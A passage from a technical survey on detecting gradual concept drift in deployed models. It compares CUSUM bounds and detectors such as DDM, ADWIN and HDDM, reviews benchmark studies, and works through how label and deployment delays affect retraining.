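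*Non-Parametric Quickest Mean Change Detection* (Liang and Veeravalli, 2021) does not assume Gaussian noise. It assumes only that the mean stays above a chosen level after the change, however else it varies. For small gaps, its test needs only the old mean and variance, and the allowance is again half the gap, here measured from the old mean to the chosen level. A slow drift does not meet the assumption until it has passed that level. If the owner chooses 11 percent, the drift reaches it after 20,000 cases. The average delay from then on is at most about 17,000 more cases, with false alarms limited to one per 10,000 cases.

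### How long the best detector takes

CUSUM theory also gives a limit on how quickly any detector can react. Let α be the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, so α = 1/10,000 means at most one false alarm per 10,000 cases on average. After a sudden change, each case adds an average of D to the evidence for it, where D is the relative entropy between the new distribution and the old one. Xie and colleagues report that CUSUM's average delay is approximately |log α| / D, and that no detector can do better in the limit as α goes to zero.

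For Gaussian noise and a jump of size d, D is d²/(2σ²). The delay is therefore:

sudden jump: 2σ²|log α| / d²

On a steady slope, each case provides more evidence than the last. The shift at the i-th case is ci, so that case contributes c²i²/(2σ²). Over t cases these contributions add up to about c²t³/(6σ²). The alarm comes when this total reaches |log α|:

slow drift: t = (6σ²|log α| / c²)^(1/3)

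With α at 1/10,000, |log α| is 9.2.

| | Sudden five-point jump | Slow drift |
|---|---|---|
| Cases before the alarm | 660 | 27,000 |
| Error rate at the alarm | 15% | 11.4% |
| Extra errors before the alarm | 33 | 180 |

Extra errors are those beyond the normal 10 percent. Their number is 0.05 times the delay for the jump and ct²/2 for the slow drift, because the drift's excess error rate grows linearly from zero.

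The formula for the slow drift agrees with a more general result. In *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021) proved that when the new distribution keeps moving, the shortest achievable delay is approximately the time at which the accumulated relative entropy reaches |log α|, the rule used above. Their example is a mean that grows exponentially, as infections do early in an epidemic wave, but a mean that changes linearly also meets their conditions.

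Simple CUSUM does not achieve this delay on a slope, because how much each case counts depends on how long ago the drift began. Liang and colleagues instead recompute the total for every possible starting point within a window of recent cases, which must be at least about as long as the expected delay. Even a detector designed for this exact drift therefore has to store about 27,000 cases, and no statistic can make up for keeping only the last 1,000.

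The calculation also assumes that the owner knows the slope in advance, which is unrealistic. Liang and colleagues instead try every slope in a plausible range and use the one that best fits the recent data. In the limit of rare false alarms, the delay is about the same as with a known slope, but with ordinary amounts of data the search probably adds to it. Han and Tsung (2005), in *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts*, compared a similar fitting method with CUSUM and one other chart on changes that develop over time and then settle. When false alarms were rare, the fitting method detected the changes fastest, except where the final level matched particular values. They also note that most work on control charts has concerned constant shifts.

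The Gaussian assumption matters less than the assumption that cases are independent. If each prediction is instead scored as right or wrong, detecting the jump takes about 750 cases and detecting the slow drift takes about 27,400. But if errors come in clusters, as they would if one faulty data feed spoiled a whole day's predictions, 27,400 cases contain less information than the same number of independent cases.

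A limit of one false alarm per 10,000 cases can be useful even when the delay is 27,000 cases, because the limit is a guarantee and real false alarms are usually much rarer. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook, gives an average of 465 observations between false alarms for a chart designed to detect rises and falls of one standard deviation with a threshold of 5. For rises alone, the average is about 930, while the guaranteed average is only 148. A stricter limit also adds relatively little delay for slow drift, because the delay depends on the cube root of |log α|. Going from one false alarm per 10,000 cases to one per million adds 50 percent to the delay for the jump but only 14 percent for the slow drift, from 27,000 to 31,000 cases.

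### Late in time but small in size

The slow drift takes 41 times as long to detect as the jump, but the model's error rate at detection is 11.4 percent, compared with 15 percent after the jump. Over the first 27,000 cases of slow drift, the model makes about 2,890 errors where a stable model would have made 2,710, a difference few users would notice.

Much of the delay comes from the small size of the change. A sudden jump of 1.35 points, to the same 11.4 percent, would take about 9,000 cases to detect. The slow drift takes exactly three times as long as a jump to the level it has reached, because when a shift grows at a steady rate, its square averages a third of its final value.

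An even slower drift is detected later, but while it is smaller. If the five-point rise took a million cases, the best detector would raise the alarm after about 126,000, when the error rate had risen by only 0.6 points. The extra errors before the alarm would roughly double, to about 395, but would be spread over more than four times as many cases. This supports the view of Hinder and colleagues, described earlier, that missing mild drift is usually less harmful.

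That reassurance depends on a detector eventually raising an alarm. If none does, the drift causes 2,500 extra errors by the time it ends, and 50 more in every 1,000 cases after that. A detector that uses a rolling reference and short windows is likely to miss the drift, because it is no more likely to raise an alarm when the error rate is 15 percent than when it is 11 percent.

More data helps less with slow drift than one might expect. Suppose the error rate rises from 10 to 15 percent, either over one year or overnight. The table shows the shortest possible detection delay for three models that differ only in how many cases they handle.

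| Cases per year | Sudden jump | Rise over one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 24 days | 30 weeks |
| 100,000 | 2.4 days | 14 weeks |
| 1,000,000 | 6 hours | 6.6 weeks |

Handling ten times as many cases in the same period cuts the detection delay for the jump by a factor of ten. It cuts the delay for the slow rise by only a little over half, because each point of change is then spread over more cases. Any wait for labels adds to both delays.

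### The window dilemma

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, go further and question whether comparing windows measures drift at all. They argue that the drift an owner perceives comes from how the detector divides the data, and not necessarily from the process behind the data. To compare the distributions at time i and a later time j, the detector must split the cases between them at some point k. But the right k depends on the two distributions, which the owner is still trying to find out. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* noted in 2020 that people can observe a distribution only indirectly, through the sample in a window.

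Their example is a Gaussian variable with a standard deviation of 1, whose mean rises from 0 to 10 between time steps 0 and 100. To compare the start with the end, a detector has to split the data at some point. The table shows the results for three split points, assuming a linear rise.

| Split at step | First window: mean (standard deviation) | Second window: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
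| 10 | 0.5 (1.0) | 5.5 (2.8) |
| 50 | 2.5 (1.8) | 7.5 (1.8) |
| 90 | 4.5 (2.8) | 9.5 (1.0) |

The true distributions have means of 0 and 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and no split recovers both. An early split describes the start well but the end badly, and a late split does the reverse. Splitting at the midpoint, which is common in practice, makes the two distributions appear to overlap far more than they do. The window means differ by 5 in every row, which is half the true change. On a straight slope, moving the split changes the apparent spread of each window but not the gap between their means. The gap grows only if the two windows together cover a longer stretch of data.

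The change in this example is ten standard deviations in 100 steps, which most detectors would find easily. Gower-Winter and colleagues say they are not commenting on whether a detector would raise an alarm. Their example shows that windows describe a drift inaccurately, and the error-rate example shows that windows can also miss one altogether.

If the distribution never changes and the cases are independent, every window has the same distribution, and a correctly calibrated test gives false alarms only at the rate the owner accepted. An alarm is therefore real evidence of change, even if it gives little information about the size or timing. This evidence is weaker in real data, where neighbouring cases often resemble each other. For example, a week of unusual weather can make two windows differ even when the climate has not changed. Hinder and colleagues add that detectors usually test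 heavily overlapping windows repeatedly, which makes each result less reliable.

Hinder and colleagues also discuss whether an unlucky split between two time windows could hide drift. Each window is an average over time, so two windows can match even though the distribution changed within both. For example, sales in two successive calendar years could have the same average even if summer and winter sales differ greatly. The researchers cite theoretical work which found that the chance of picking such a split is essentially zero. That result covers only exact matches, so a detector can still miss slow drift, where the windows differ by too little for the available cases to show it.

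*The Window Dilemma* also argues that drift detection is "ill-posed", because owners can rarely check whether an alarm was right. Real data do not come with a record of when drift occurred. Better accuracy after an alarm does not show that the alarm was right, since retraining on newer data often helps whether or not anything changed at that moment. Gower-Winter and colleagues' comparison of classifiers made them doubt the present use of drift detection, but they do not call it pointless. They want methods that describe how the data are changing as well as when.

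For slow drift, that would mean estimating the slope, which takes about as much data. In the running example, a straight line fitted to the errors needs about 33,900 cases before its slope is three standard errors above zero, compared with 37,300 for the two neighbouring windows. Even then, the 95 percent range for the slope would typically run from about a third of the true value to five-thirds of it. The owner would know that the model was getting worse, but not whether a five-point rise in the error rate would take 60,000 cases or 290,000.

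## Detectors that watch the error rate, and how they fare on gradual drift

In the running example, where the error rate climbs from 10 to 15 percent over 100,000 cases, the best possible detector needs about 27,000 cases to raise an alarm, and it must be given the slope in advance. Owners usually rely instead on general-purpose error-based detectors, among the best known of which are DDM, EDDM, ADWIN and HDDM. All four read a stream of right and wrong predictions. They differ mainly in how they summarise the past, which largely determines how they respond to a slow rise in errors.

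### DDM

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004) introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in *Learning with Drift Detection*. They reason that a model which keeps learning from a stable stream should make fewer errors over time, so a clear rise in errors suggests that the stream has changed.

After each case i, DDM updates the error rate p_i over all cases since its last reset, and the standard error of that rate, s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i). It also remembers p_min and s_min, the values of both at the moment when their sum was lowest. It has two thresholds:

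warning: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2s_min

drift: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3s_min

p_i is an average over the whole history, so a long stable period dilutes any later change. The table shows how long DDM would take to detect the change in the running example if its stored minimum were exactly right, at 10 percent, when the change began.

| Stable cases before the change | Delay, sudden five-point jump | Delay, slow drift |
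|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,400 | 34,000 |
| 100,000 | 4,000 | 33,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 12,000 | 50,000 |

A longer history also makes s_min smaller, which lowers the alarm threshold. This roughly offsets the dilution for the slow drift, up to 100,000 stable cases, but not for the jump, where the delay grows with the square root of the history's length.

In practice the stored minimum is often wrong. Suppose the true error rate is 10 percent, but the model happens to make only 30 errors in its first 400 cases, or 7.5 percent. The sum p_min + s_min is then 8.8 percent, and the running average will almost never get that low again, so the drift threshold stays at 11.5 percent. If the slow drift begins after 100,000 stable cases, the running average takes about another 107,000 cases to cross that threshold. By then the error rate has already reached 15 percent and stopped rising.

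The original tests of DDM included little gradual drift. Gama, Medas and colleagues used eight artificial datasets with only 1,000 cases in each stable period, and in most of them every label flips at the change. In the one dataset they call gradual, a circular class boundary moves in small jumps through four fixed positions. On that dataset, DDM cut a decision tree's final error rate from 20.5 to 10.9 percent. It made little difference to a neural network (23.3 to 22.5) and almost none to a perceptron, a simple linear classifier (41.0 to 41.3).

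### EDDM

Manuel Baena-García and colleagues proposed EDDM, the Early Drift Detection Method, in 2006 as a version of DDM that would be better at gradual change. It tracks the number of cases between one error and the next, which shrinks as errors become more frequent. The rule appears in scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift detection.EDDM*, the documentation of a Python package for data streams. EDDM stores the average distance between errors, p′, and its standard deviation, s′, along with the values of both when p′ + 2s′ was at its highest. It then computes a ratio:

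(p′ + 2s′) / (p′_max + 2s′_max)

A ratio below 0.95 is a warning, and a ratio below 0.90 means drift.

When a model errs on 10 percent of cases, the average distance between errors is 10 cases and p′ + 2s′ is about 29. An error rate of 11.1 percent lowers p′ + 2s′ to 90 percent of that value. EDDM should therefore be able to catch a rise of about one point, but only once the rise shows up in an average over all errors since the last reset. After 100,000 stable cases, the slow drift would take about 90,000 more cases to move the average that far.

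EDDM responds slowly once its history is long, but early on it gives many false alarms because its thresholds do not depend on how much data it has. After 100 errors, chance alone typically moves p′ + 2s′ by about 12 percent, which is more than the change needed to trigger an alarm.

### ADWIN

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids a permanent running average. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, wanted to spare users from having to guess how fast their data would change. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results that grows while the error rate is stable. As each case arrives, it tries many ways of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it raises an alarm and drops the oldest cases. The threshold is:

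ε = √( (1/2)(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ) )

Here n is the length of the whole window and δ is the false-alarm probability that the user accepts. The practical version uses a tighter threshold based on the observed variance. It also groups old results into blocks of increasing size, so its memory use grows only with the logarithm of the window's length.

Bifet and Gavaldà prove two guarantees. If the true error rate has been constant throughout the window, the probability of a false alarm at any one step is at most δ. If the true averages of the two parts differ by more than 2ε for some split, ADWIN drops the older part with a probability of at least 1 − δ. They then work out what happens when a steady rise follows a long stable period:

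1. After n₁ cases of a rise with slope c, the average of the new part is cn₁/2 above the old rate.
2. The threshold for a part of that length shrinks in proportion to 1/√n₁.
3. The difference therefore overtakes the threshold when n₁ is proportional to c^(−2/3), the same power as in the arithmetic for neighbouring windows.

From then on, the window stays at about that length while the error rate keeps rising. Bifet and Gavaldà show that this length is within a constant factor of the best one for estimating the current error rate, but this does not guarantee an early alarm. If the error rate rises eight times more slowly, the wait for an alarm is four times as long.

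With the usual setting of δ = 0.002, the slow drift in the example would trigger ADWIN after about 30,000 cases, at an error rate of 11.5 percent. That is close to the theoretical best, although the two figures assume different limits on false alarms. This speed depends on having a long stable record to compare newer cases with. If monitoring starts when the drift is already under way, the error rate is rising in both parts of the window, and detection takes about 49,000 cases. ADWIN also tends to raise several alarms during one long drift, because it drops old cases after each alarm while the error rate keeps rising, and this makes its performance harder to score.

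### HDDM

DDM's thresholds assume that the error rate varies roughly like a normal distribution. Frías-Blanco, del Campo-Ávila and colleagues drop that assumption in *Online and Non-parametric Drift Detection Methods Based on Hoeffding's Bounds*. Their method, HDDM, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value, whatever their distribution. HDDM comes in two versions.

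HDDM_A uses plain averages. It stores totals for the whole stream and for the stretch up to a single cut-point, which it places where the running average plus its margin of error was lowest. *Learning with Online Drift Detection* describes a closely related design and points out that it needs only a fixed number of counters. With n cases before the cut and m after it, HDDM_A raises an alarm when the later average exceeds the earlier one by:

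ε = √( (1/2)(1/n + 1/m) ln(1/α) )

The supplement to the HDDM paper proves that a single comparison then gives a false alarm with a probability of at most α, which is 0.001 by default in scikit-multiflow. The threshold is high because the test assumes so little. Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for the largest possible variance, so at an error rate of 10 percent the threshold is about six standard errors. The slow drift would take about 38,000 cases to reach it, even with a long stable record and a cut-point exactly where the drift began.

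HDDM_W uses a weighted average in which recent cases count most. By default, scikit-multiflow gives the newest case a weight of 0.05, so the last 40 cases carry almost 90 percent of the total weight. The detector's threshold comes from McDiarmid's inequality, a generalisation of Hoeffding's, and at these settings the recent average has to exceed the earlier one by about 42 percentage points. That suits a sudden breakdown, but a five-point rise is far too small to detect, however long it lasts, unless the owner chooses a smaller weight to lengthen the memory.

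### A controlled comparison

In *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022) compared DDM, EDDM, ADWIN, both versions of HDDM and several data-based detectors on the same data. They generated three artificial datasets, each with ten random seeds. SEA has three numerical inputs, while AGRAW1 and AGRAW2 imitate loan applications with nine inputs, some of them categorical. The drift was either abrupt or gradual, with a width of 500, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 cases.

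They trained a model on the first part of each stream and divided the rest into equal batches, the first two of which were meant to be free of drift. They paired every error-based detector with five kinds of classifier and never retrained the model. They then measured three things:

- the share of the ten seeds in which the detector missed the drift
- the false-alarm rate, which is the share of drift-free batches that the detector flagged
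- the delay, which is the number of batches between the start of the drift and the alarm, divided by the total number of test batches.

In the abrupt-drift tests, ADWIN detected every drift in the right batch with no false alarms, whichever classifier it monitored. DDM and EDDM missed every drift in all three datasets, even with the most favourable classifier. HDDM_A missed 80 percent on SEA, 70 percent on AGRAW1 and 90 percent on AGRAW2. HDDM_W did well with most classifiers on the two loan datasets, AGRAW1 and AGRAW2, but with one classifier it flagged every drift-free batch of AGRAW2. The data-based detectors were less precise. On SEA, those that caught every drift also flagged 10 to 40 percent of the drift-free batches.

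Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues do not explain why DDM and EDDM failed so completely. One possible reason is that a model that never learns gives DDM no falling error rate to compare against, and a chance run of few errors early on can then set the threshold too high.

Only detectors that had caught every abrupt drift on a dataset were tested on gradual drift, because an owner does not know in advance which kind will occur. That is a sensible way to choose a detector, but it means that EDDM, which was designed for gradual change, was never tested on it here. ADWIN and HDDM_W were the only error-based detectors tested on gradual drift.

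The delay of these two detectors hardly changed up to a width of 10,000 cases and rose slightly at 20,000. Their false-alarm rate changed far more, from zero at widths of up to 1,000 cases to as much as 100 percent at 10,000 and 20,000. The data-based detectors had longer delays, but their false-alarm rates stayed fairly steady across widths. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues doubt that error-based detectors are usable in practice, and give inflation as an example of the slow change that would cause problems.

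### Were the false alarms really false?

ADWIN had more false alarms when the drift was 20,000 cases wide than when it was abrupt. The width of a drift cannot affect data from before the drift begins. So unless something else in the set-up changed with the width, the first two batches, which counted as drift-free, must have contained new cases as well as old ones.

The way the data were made could easily have caused this. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues used MOA, whose usual method for gradual drift mixes old and new cases along an S-shaped curve. Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, give the formula for such a curve. At time t, the share of new cases is:

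1 / (1 + e^(−4(t − k)/w))

The transition has width w and is centred at k, where half the cases are new. New cases appear well before k, making up 12 percent of cases at k − w/2 and 27 percent at k − w/4.

Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues do not say whether they placed the start of the drift at the beginning of this curve or at its centre. If they placed it at the centre, about 170 new cases would have arrived before the official start at a width of 1,000, and about 3,500 at a width of 20,000. That would explain why false alarms appeared only at the larger widths. It would also explain why the delay rose so little, since half the cases would already be new at the point from which the delay was measured. Many of the "false" alarms would then have been early and correct.

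The evidence is limited because each stream had only two drift-free batches, so a false-alarm rate of 100 percent means that the detector flagged both.

### Imbalanced classes and real data

ADWIN's perfect record also depended on the two classes being equally common. When one class was twice as common as the other, its delay rose from zero to about 0.8 of the length of the test data, though it still gave no false alarms. HDDM_W had a delay of zero, but it flagged every batch, including the drift-free ones. Any detector that does this will have zero delay, so a short delay is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate. Adding 10 or 20 percent noise made little difference, probably because the noise was the same before and after the drift.

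The first real dataset, ELECT2, records whether electricity prices in New South Wales went up or down. The known drift came on May 2, 1997, when wholesale trade with neighbouring regions began. ADWIN flagged only the correct week, even though the imbalance that week was about one to six, far worse than the ratio that had severely impaired it on artificial data. DDM also flagged only the correct week with three of the five classifiers, although it had missed every artificial drift. EDDM and both versions of HDDM flagged every week, including those without drift.

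The second real dataset, Airlines, is used to predict flight delays, and its drift is the difference between weekdays and the weekend. After training on Monday and Tuesday, a good detector should flag Friday but not Wednesday or Thursday. ADWIN did best with a naive Bayes classifier, flagging Friday but also one of the two earlier days. With the other classifiers, it flagged both earlier days. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest that so many false alarms may point to a gradual drift, but this relies on their result from the artificial data. Ordinary differences between one weekday and the next would explain the alarms just as well.

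### Drift in a subgroup

When drift affects only some cases, the unaffected cases dilute its effect on the overall error rate, just as a long history does. If a group makes up a share g of all cases and its error rate rises by D, the overall rate rises by only g × D.

Giobergia and colleagues show a case in which a model's accuracy falls to zero on a subgroup that makes up 2 percent of the data. Overall accuracy therefore drops by only about 2 percentage points, which the model's owner could easily overlook.

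They tested detectors on this problem with artificial loan applications from the same Agrawal generator. A program picked a random subgroup, such as applicants aged 50 to 60 within a certain salary range, and changed the rule for approving their loans. Each stream had 200,000 cases, and the rule changed gradually over 100,000 of them. For every subgroup size, from 1 percent of the data to all of it, they ran 50 streams with drift and 50 without. The detectors were DDM, EDDM, HDDM_W and FHDDM, a faster variant of HDDM.

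All four detectors were nearly perfect when the subgroup made up about 10 percent or more of the data, but none was satisfactory below that. The false-alarm rate did not depend on subgroup size, so the failures on small subgroups were missed drifts. DDM detected drift in somewhat smaller subgroups than the others did, and EDDM needed larger ones.

DDM looks much better on gradual drift in these results than in the earlier comparison, but the test was easier. Giobergia and colleagues searched for the best settings on the same kind of data. They also tested only whether each stream contained a drift, based on the number of alarms a detector raised over the whole stream. A detector could therefore pass even if it raised most of its alarms after the change was complete. The 10 percent limit is probably optimistic for an owner who needs to know in time to act.

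Monitoring each group separately helps a great deal if the owner knows which groups to monitor. Suppose a model errs on 10 percent of cases, and the error rate for a group making up 2 percent of them jumps to 60 percent. The overall rate rises by one point. A CUSUM detector tuned to a rise of this size in the overall rate, with an actual average of one false alarm per 10,000 cases, takes about 2,300 cases to detect it. (The CUSUM delays given earlier are longer relative to the size of the rise because they assumed a guaranteed limit on false alarms, which requires a higher threshold.) A similar detector that monitors only the group, with one false alarm per 10,000 of its members, needs about ten members, who arrive within roughly 500 cases. The owner could run 50 such detectors, one for each 2 percent of the data, and still average only one false alarm per 10,000 cases in total. But this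 advantage disappears if the affected cases are spread evenly across the 50 groups, because each group's error rate then rises by only one point.

Aguiar and Cano (2023), in *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, built a much larger benchmark of 2,760 artificial streams. Each drifting stream has one drift, which can affect part or all of one or more classes. They tested nine error-based detectors, including Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM. The table covers five of them. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

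| Detector | Drifts caught | Precision | Delay in cases | False alarms per stable stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 34.5% | 7.4% | 2,192 | 3.8 |
| Page–Hinkley | 72.2% | 5.2% | 1,867 | 12.5 |
| HDDM | 76.6% | 1.7% | 1,271 | 41.8 |
| DDM | 5.5% | 1.8% | 2,168 | 2.7 |
| EDDM | 95.2% | 0.0% | 15 | 62,914 |

EDDM's high detection rate and short delay are not evidence that it detects drift well, because it raised alarms so often that one was bound to follow each drift. ADWIN had the best precision but still gave about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

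Local drift was harder to detect. ADWIN caught 22 percent of drifts that affected part of one class, 39 percent of those that affected all of one class, and 43 percent of those that affected all of several classes. Page–Hinkley caught 64, 76 and 76 percent, respectively. Both detectors did worst on streams with only two classes in which the drift affected part of one class.

Incremental changes were also difficult to detect. When the points in one class moved gradually to a new place, ADWIN caught 21 percent of the drifts, with an average delay of 2,885 cases. When a new class appeared, it caught between 52 and 58 percent, with a delay of 1,100 to 1,200 cases.

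The model in this benchmark was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that keeps learning from new labels. Its error rate falls as it learns, and some detectors raise an alarm at a fall as well as a rise. The tree can also adapt to a slow drift as it happens, which leaves little increase in errors to detect. A model that stays fixed between retrainings would not adapt, so its error rate would rise and the drift should be easier to detect. Aguiar and Cano note that the order of difficulty might change with another model.

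### Measuring how well a detector works

These studies rank the same detectors differently partly because they use different measures. Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, compares eight measures. To illustrate them, suppose a stream has drifts at cases 10,000 and 30,000, and a detector raises alarms at 4,000, 10,500 and 22,000. If an alarm counts as correct when it comes within 2,000 cases after a drift, the detector has caught one drift, missed the other and given two false alarms.

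| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection rate | Share of drifts with no correct alarm | 50% |
| Mean time to detection | Average delay over the drifts caught | 500 |
| Mean time between false alarms | Average gap between false alarms | 18,000 |
| False alarm rate | One divided by that gap | 1 in 18,000 |
| Mean time ratio | Gap between false alarms ÷ delay × share caught | 18 |
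| D1 | Average distance from each alarm to the nearest drift | 4,833 |
| D2 | Average distance from each drift to the nearest alarm | 4,250 |
| R | Distance from 1 of the ratio of drifts to alarms | 0.33 |

The mean time ratio is the combined score used in Lukats and colleagues' benchmark of label-free detectors, where a detector that missed three of five drifts ranked first. D1 and D2 need no deadline, which is useful for gradual drift, but they give credit for lucky alarms. In the example, D2 counts the false alarm at 22,000 as a response to the drift at 30,000. R only compares totals, so a detector with the right number of alarms in the wrong places gets a perfect score.

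All eight measures require knowing when the drifts really occurred, so on real data many researchers instead use the accuracy of a classifier rebuilt after each alarm, as Lukats and colleagues did on ten of their streams. Komorniczak tested whether this works by replacing the detector with one that ignored the data and raised alarms at random with a set probability. The main experiment used five kinds of classifier and 500 artificial streams, each with 100,000 cases and between 3 and 25 abrupt drifts.

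Higher accuracy went mainly with fewer missed drifts, which is reassuring because a missed drift leaves an outdated model in service. But it also went with more false alarms and with alarms further from the drifts. The link with false alarms is partly a result of the design, since a random detector can catch more drifts only by raising more alarms, so the experiment does not show that good detectors give more false alarms. However, the experiment shows that frequent rebuilding can produce high accuracy even when the detector has detected nothing. Komorniczak also cites a 2017 study in which Albert Bifet, one of ADWIN's inventors, found that rebuilding a classifier at fixed intervals gave better accuracy than any detector in the study.

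Accuracy also depends on what the system does after an alarm. Aguiar and Cano tested ADWIN with a Hoeffding tree on streams where part of one class drifted. On its own, the tree was right 66.9 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 50.1 percent when they replaced the whole tree after each alarm, but rose to 70.7 percent when they gave each branch its own ADWIN detector and replaced only the affected branches.

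Some artificial data cannot separate good detectors from bad ones. In Komorniczak's tests on seven generators, drift barely changed the classifier's accuracy on two of them, Agrawal and Sine, and that accuracy had almost no relation to detection quality. This may be because Komorniczak created the drifts by restarting the generator with a new random seed. In both generators the labelling rule is a separate setting, so a new seed need not change it. The finding therefore does not carry over to studies that switched the rule itself, as Giobergia and colleagues did.

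Accuracy is an even weaker guide to detection quality when drift is gradual. In a further 1,500 streams with abrupt, gradual and incremental drift, the relation between accuracy and delay shifted when the change was slow, and longer delays went with higher accuracy. A late alarm does less harm to accuracy in a slow drift, and a model rebuilt late in the transition has more examples of the new rule to learn from. Several alarms during one transition can also raise accuracy, because each rebuild brings the model closer to the new rule, but most measures of detection quality count the extra alarms as errors. ADWIN tends to raise several alarms during a long, gradual drift, so it can score well or badly on the same drift depending on the measure.

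## From first decline to new model: where the time goes

The delay before an alarm is only part of the time that an outdated model stays in use. When an error-based detector triggers retraining, the full sequence is:

1. The change begins, and the model starts to make more errors.
2. One label delay later, the first labels from after the change arrive.
3. The detector accumulates enough of these labels to raise an alarm.
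4. The team collects enough new labelled cases to train on.
5. The team trains a new model.
6. The team validates the new model and puts it into service. Steps 5 and 6 together take up the deployment delay.

The old model keeps making predictions until the end of step 6, as Dasari also stresses. The organisation still has to decide on every loan or transaction, and it has no better model ready. Going back to an earlier version rarely helps against drift, because that version learned from even older data. A model that learns from each label as it arrives would avoid the last three steps, but some organisations rule this out. For example, the security policies of BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, forbid feeding live data into a model without manual checks. Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues report in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts* that the bank typically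 waits 10 days for labels and 28 days for deployment.

The table applies the bank's delays to the running example, in which a model handles 100,000 cases a year and its error rate rises from 10 to 15 percent. It assumes the fastest possible detector and a team that starts retraining the model as soon as the alarm sounds.

| Stage | Overnight jump | Rise over one year |
|---|---|---|
| Enough cases arrive for an alarm | 2.4 days | 99 days |
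| The last of their labels arrive | 10 days | 10 days |
| Training, validation and deployment | 28 days | 28 days |
| Total | 40 days | 137 days |

After the jump, the label and deployment delays account for 38 of the 40 days, so a better detector would hardly help. For the slow rise, detection takes almost three quarters of the time.

The delays also reverse the earlier comparison of damage. Before the alarm, the jump caused 33 extra errors and the slow rise caused 180, but by the time a new model is in service, the jump has caused about 550 and the slow rise about 350.

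### Training on data from before or during the change

A model trained right after an alarm learns mostly from cases that predate the change. Suppose the team trains on the latest 60 days of labelled data, or about 16,400 cases. When the alarm for the jump sounds, only about 660 of them, or 4 percent, date from after the change, so the new model will learn something close to the old relation. If the team waits until all 60 days of data date from after the change, training starts 58 days later and the model enters service on day 98 instead of day 40.

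Waiting helps less when drift is gradual. Suppose the slow rise happens because cases that follow a new rule steadily replace cases that follow the old one. About 19 percent of the cases in the 60-day window follow the new rule when the alarm sounds, but about 37 percent of arriving cases do by the time the new model enters service on day 137. The new model is therefore out of date on its first day. Any window that starts before the end of the year will still contain cases of both kinds, so the team will have to retrain again however well it times the first attempt.

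One remedy is to discard all training data from before the change. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, start the training window at the detector's estimate of when the drift began. This works well for a sudden change if the estimate is accurate. For gradual drift, it removes the cases from before the transition but keeps those from the transition itself, and early in the transition most cases still follow the old rule.

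Old and new data also mix in the figures a team uses to decide whether retraining is worthwhile. Sadeghian and colleagues retrain only if accuracy has fallen far enough below its level before the drift. If the detector places the start of the drift too late, the "before" period includes some of the decline, and the fall looks smaller than it is. In a test with an abrupt change, this made the estimate of pre-drift accuracy wrong by 8.1 percentage points. Leaving out the last 200 cases before the estimated start reduced the error to 0.3 points. On a stream whose labelling rule kept reversing, leaving out the same number of cases reduced the error only from 42 to 31 points.

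Sadeghian and colleagues expect this problem to be worst under gradual drift, where detection is slowest. Their one test of gradual drift did not show it, because the estimated start came only 15 cases after the true one. But on the same stream, simple triggered retraining had retrained about once every 2,300 cases before the drift began, so an alarm could easily have fallen near the start by chance.

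The amount of new data needed for retraining varies by application. Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain after Drift*, retrained forecasting models on 128, 512 or 2,048 readings after each alarm. For one type of neural network, 512 readings gave the best forecasts for a simulated chemical plant but the worst for recordings of human movement. Too few readings make the new model unreliable, but waiting for more keeps the old one in service longer.

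Their method, CALIPER, estimates the right amount of data without repeatedly training the full model. It uses the readings since the alarm to predict each new reading several times, each time giving more weight to past moments that resemble the present. If predictions keep improving as that weight increases, and there are enough close matches, the data probably contain a stable pattern, and retraining begins. CALIPER usually did best or second best against the three fixed sizes. But Fujiwara and colleagues studied only sudden drift, where every reading after the change follows the new pattern.

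### How far behind a scheduled model runs

A team that retrains on a schedule doesn't wait for an alarm, but its deployed model still lags behind current conditions. A simple measure of this lag, or staleness, is the time between a prediction and the midpoint of the period the training data covers. Suppose the team trains on W days of data every P days.

1. On the day of training, the newest labelled case is one label delay old. The middle of the training window is another W/2 days older.
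2. The model enters service one deployment delay later. Its staleness on that day is W/2 + label delay + deployment delay.
3. The model then serves for P days before its successor arrives. Its staleness grows by one day per day, which adds P/2 on average.

average staleness = W/2 + label delay + deployment delay + P/2

With a 60-day window, the bank's delays of 10 and 28 days, and retraining every 30 days, the average is 30 + 10 + 28 + 15 = 83 days. It rises from 68 days when a model enters service to 98 days just before its replacement.

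Under steady drift, a model that learns the average relation in its window is always about 83 days behind. If each year of staleness adds five percentage points to the error rate, this lag adds about 1.1 points. The table shows how much the owner could gain by changing one quantity at a time.

| Change | Average staleness |
|---|---|
| None | 83 days |
| Retrain every 15 days instead of 30 | 75.5 days |
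| Retrain every day | 68.5 days |
| Halve the label delay | 78 days |
| Halve the deployment delay | 69 days |
| Halve the training window | 68 days |

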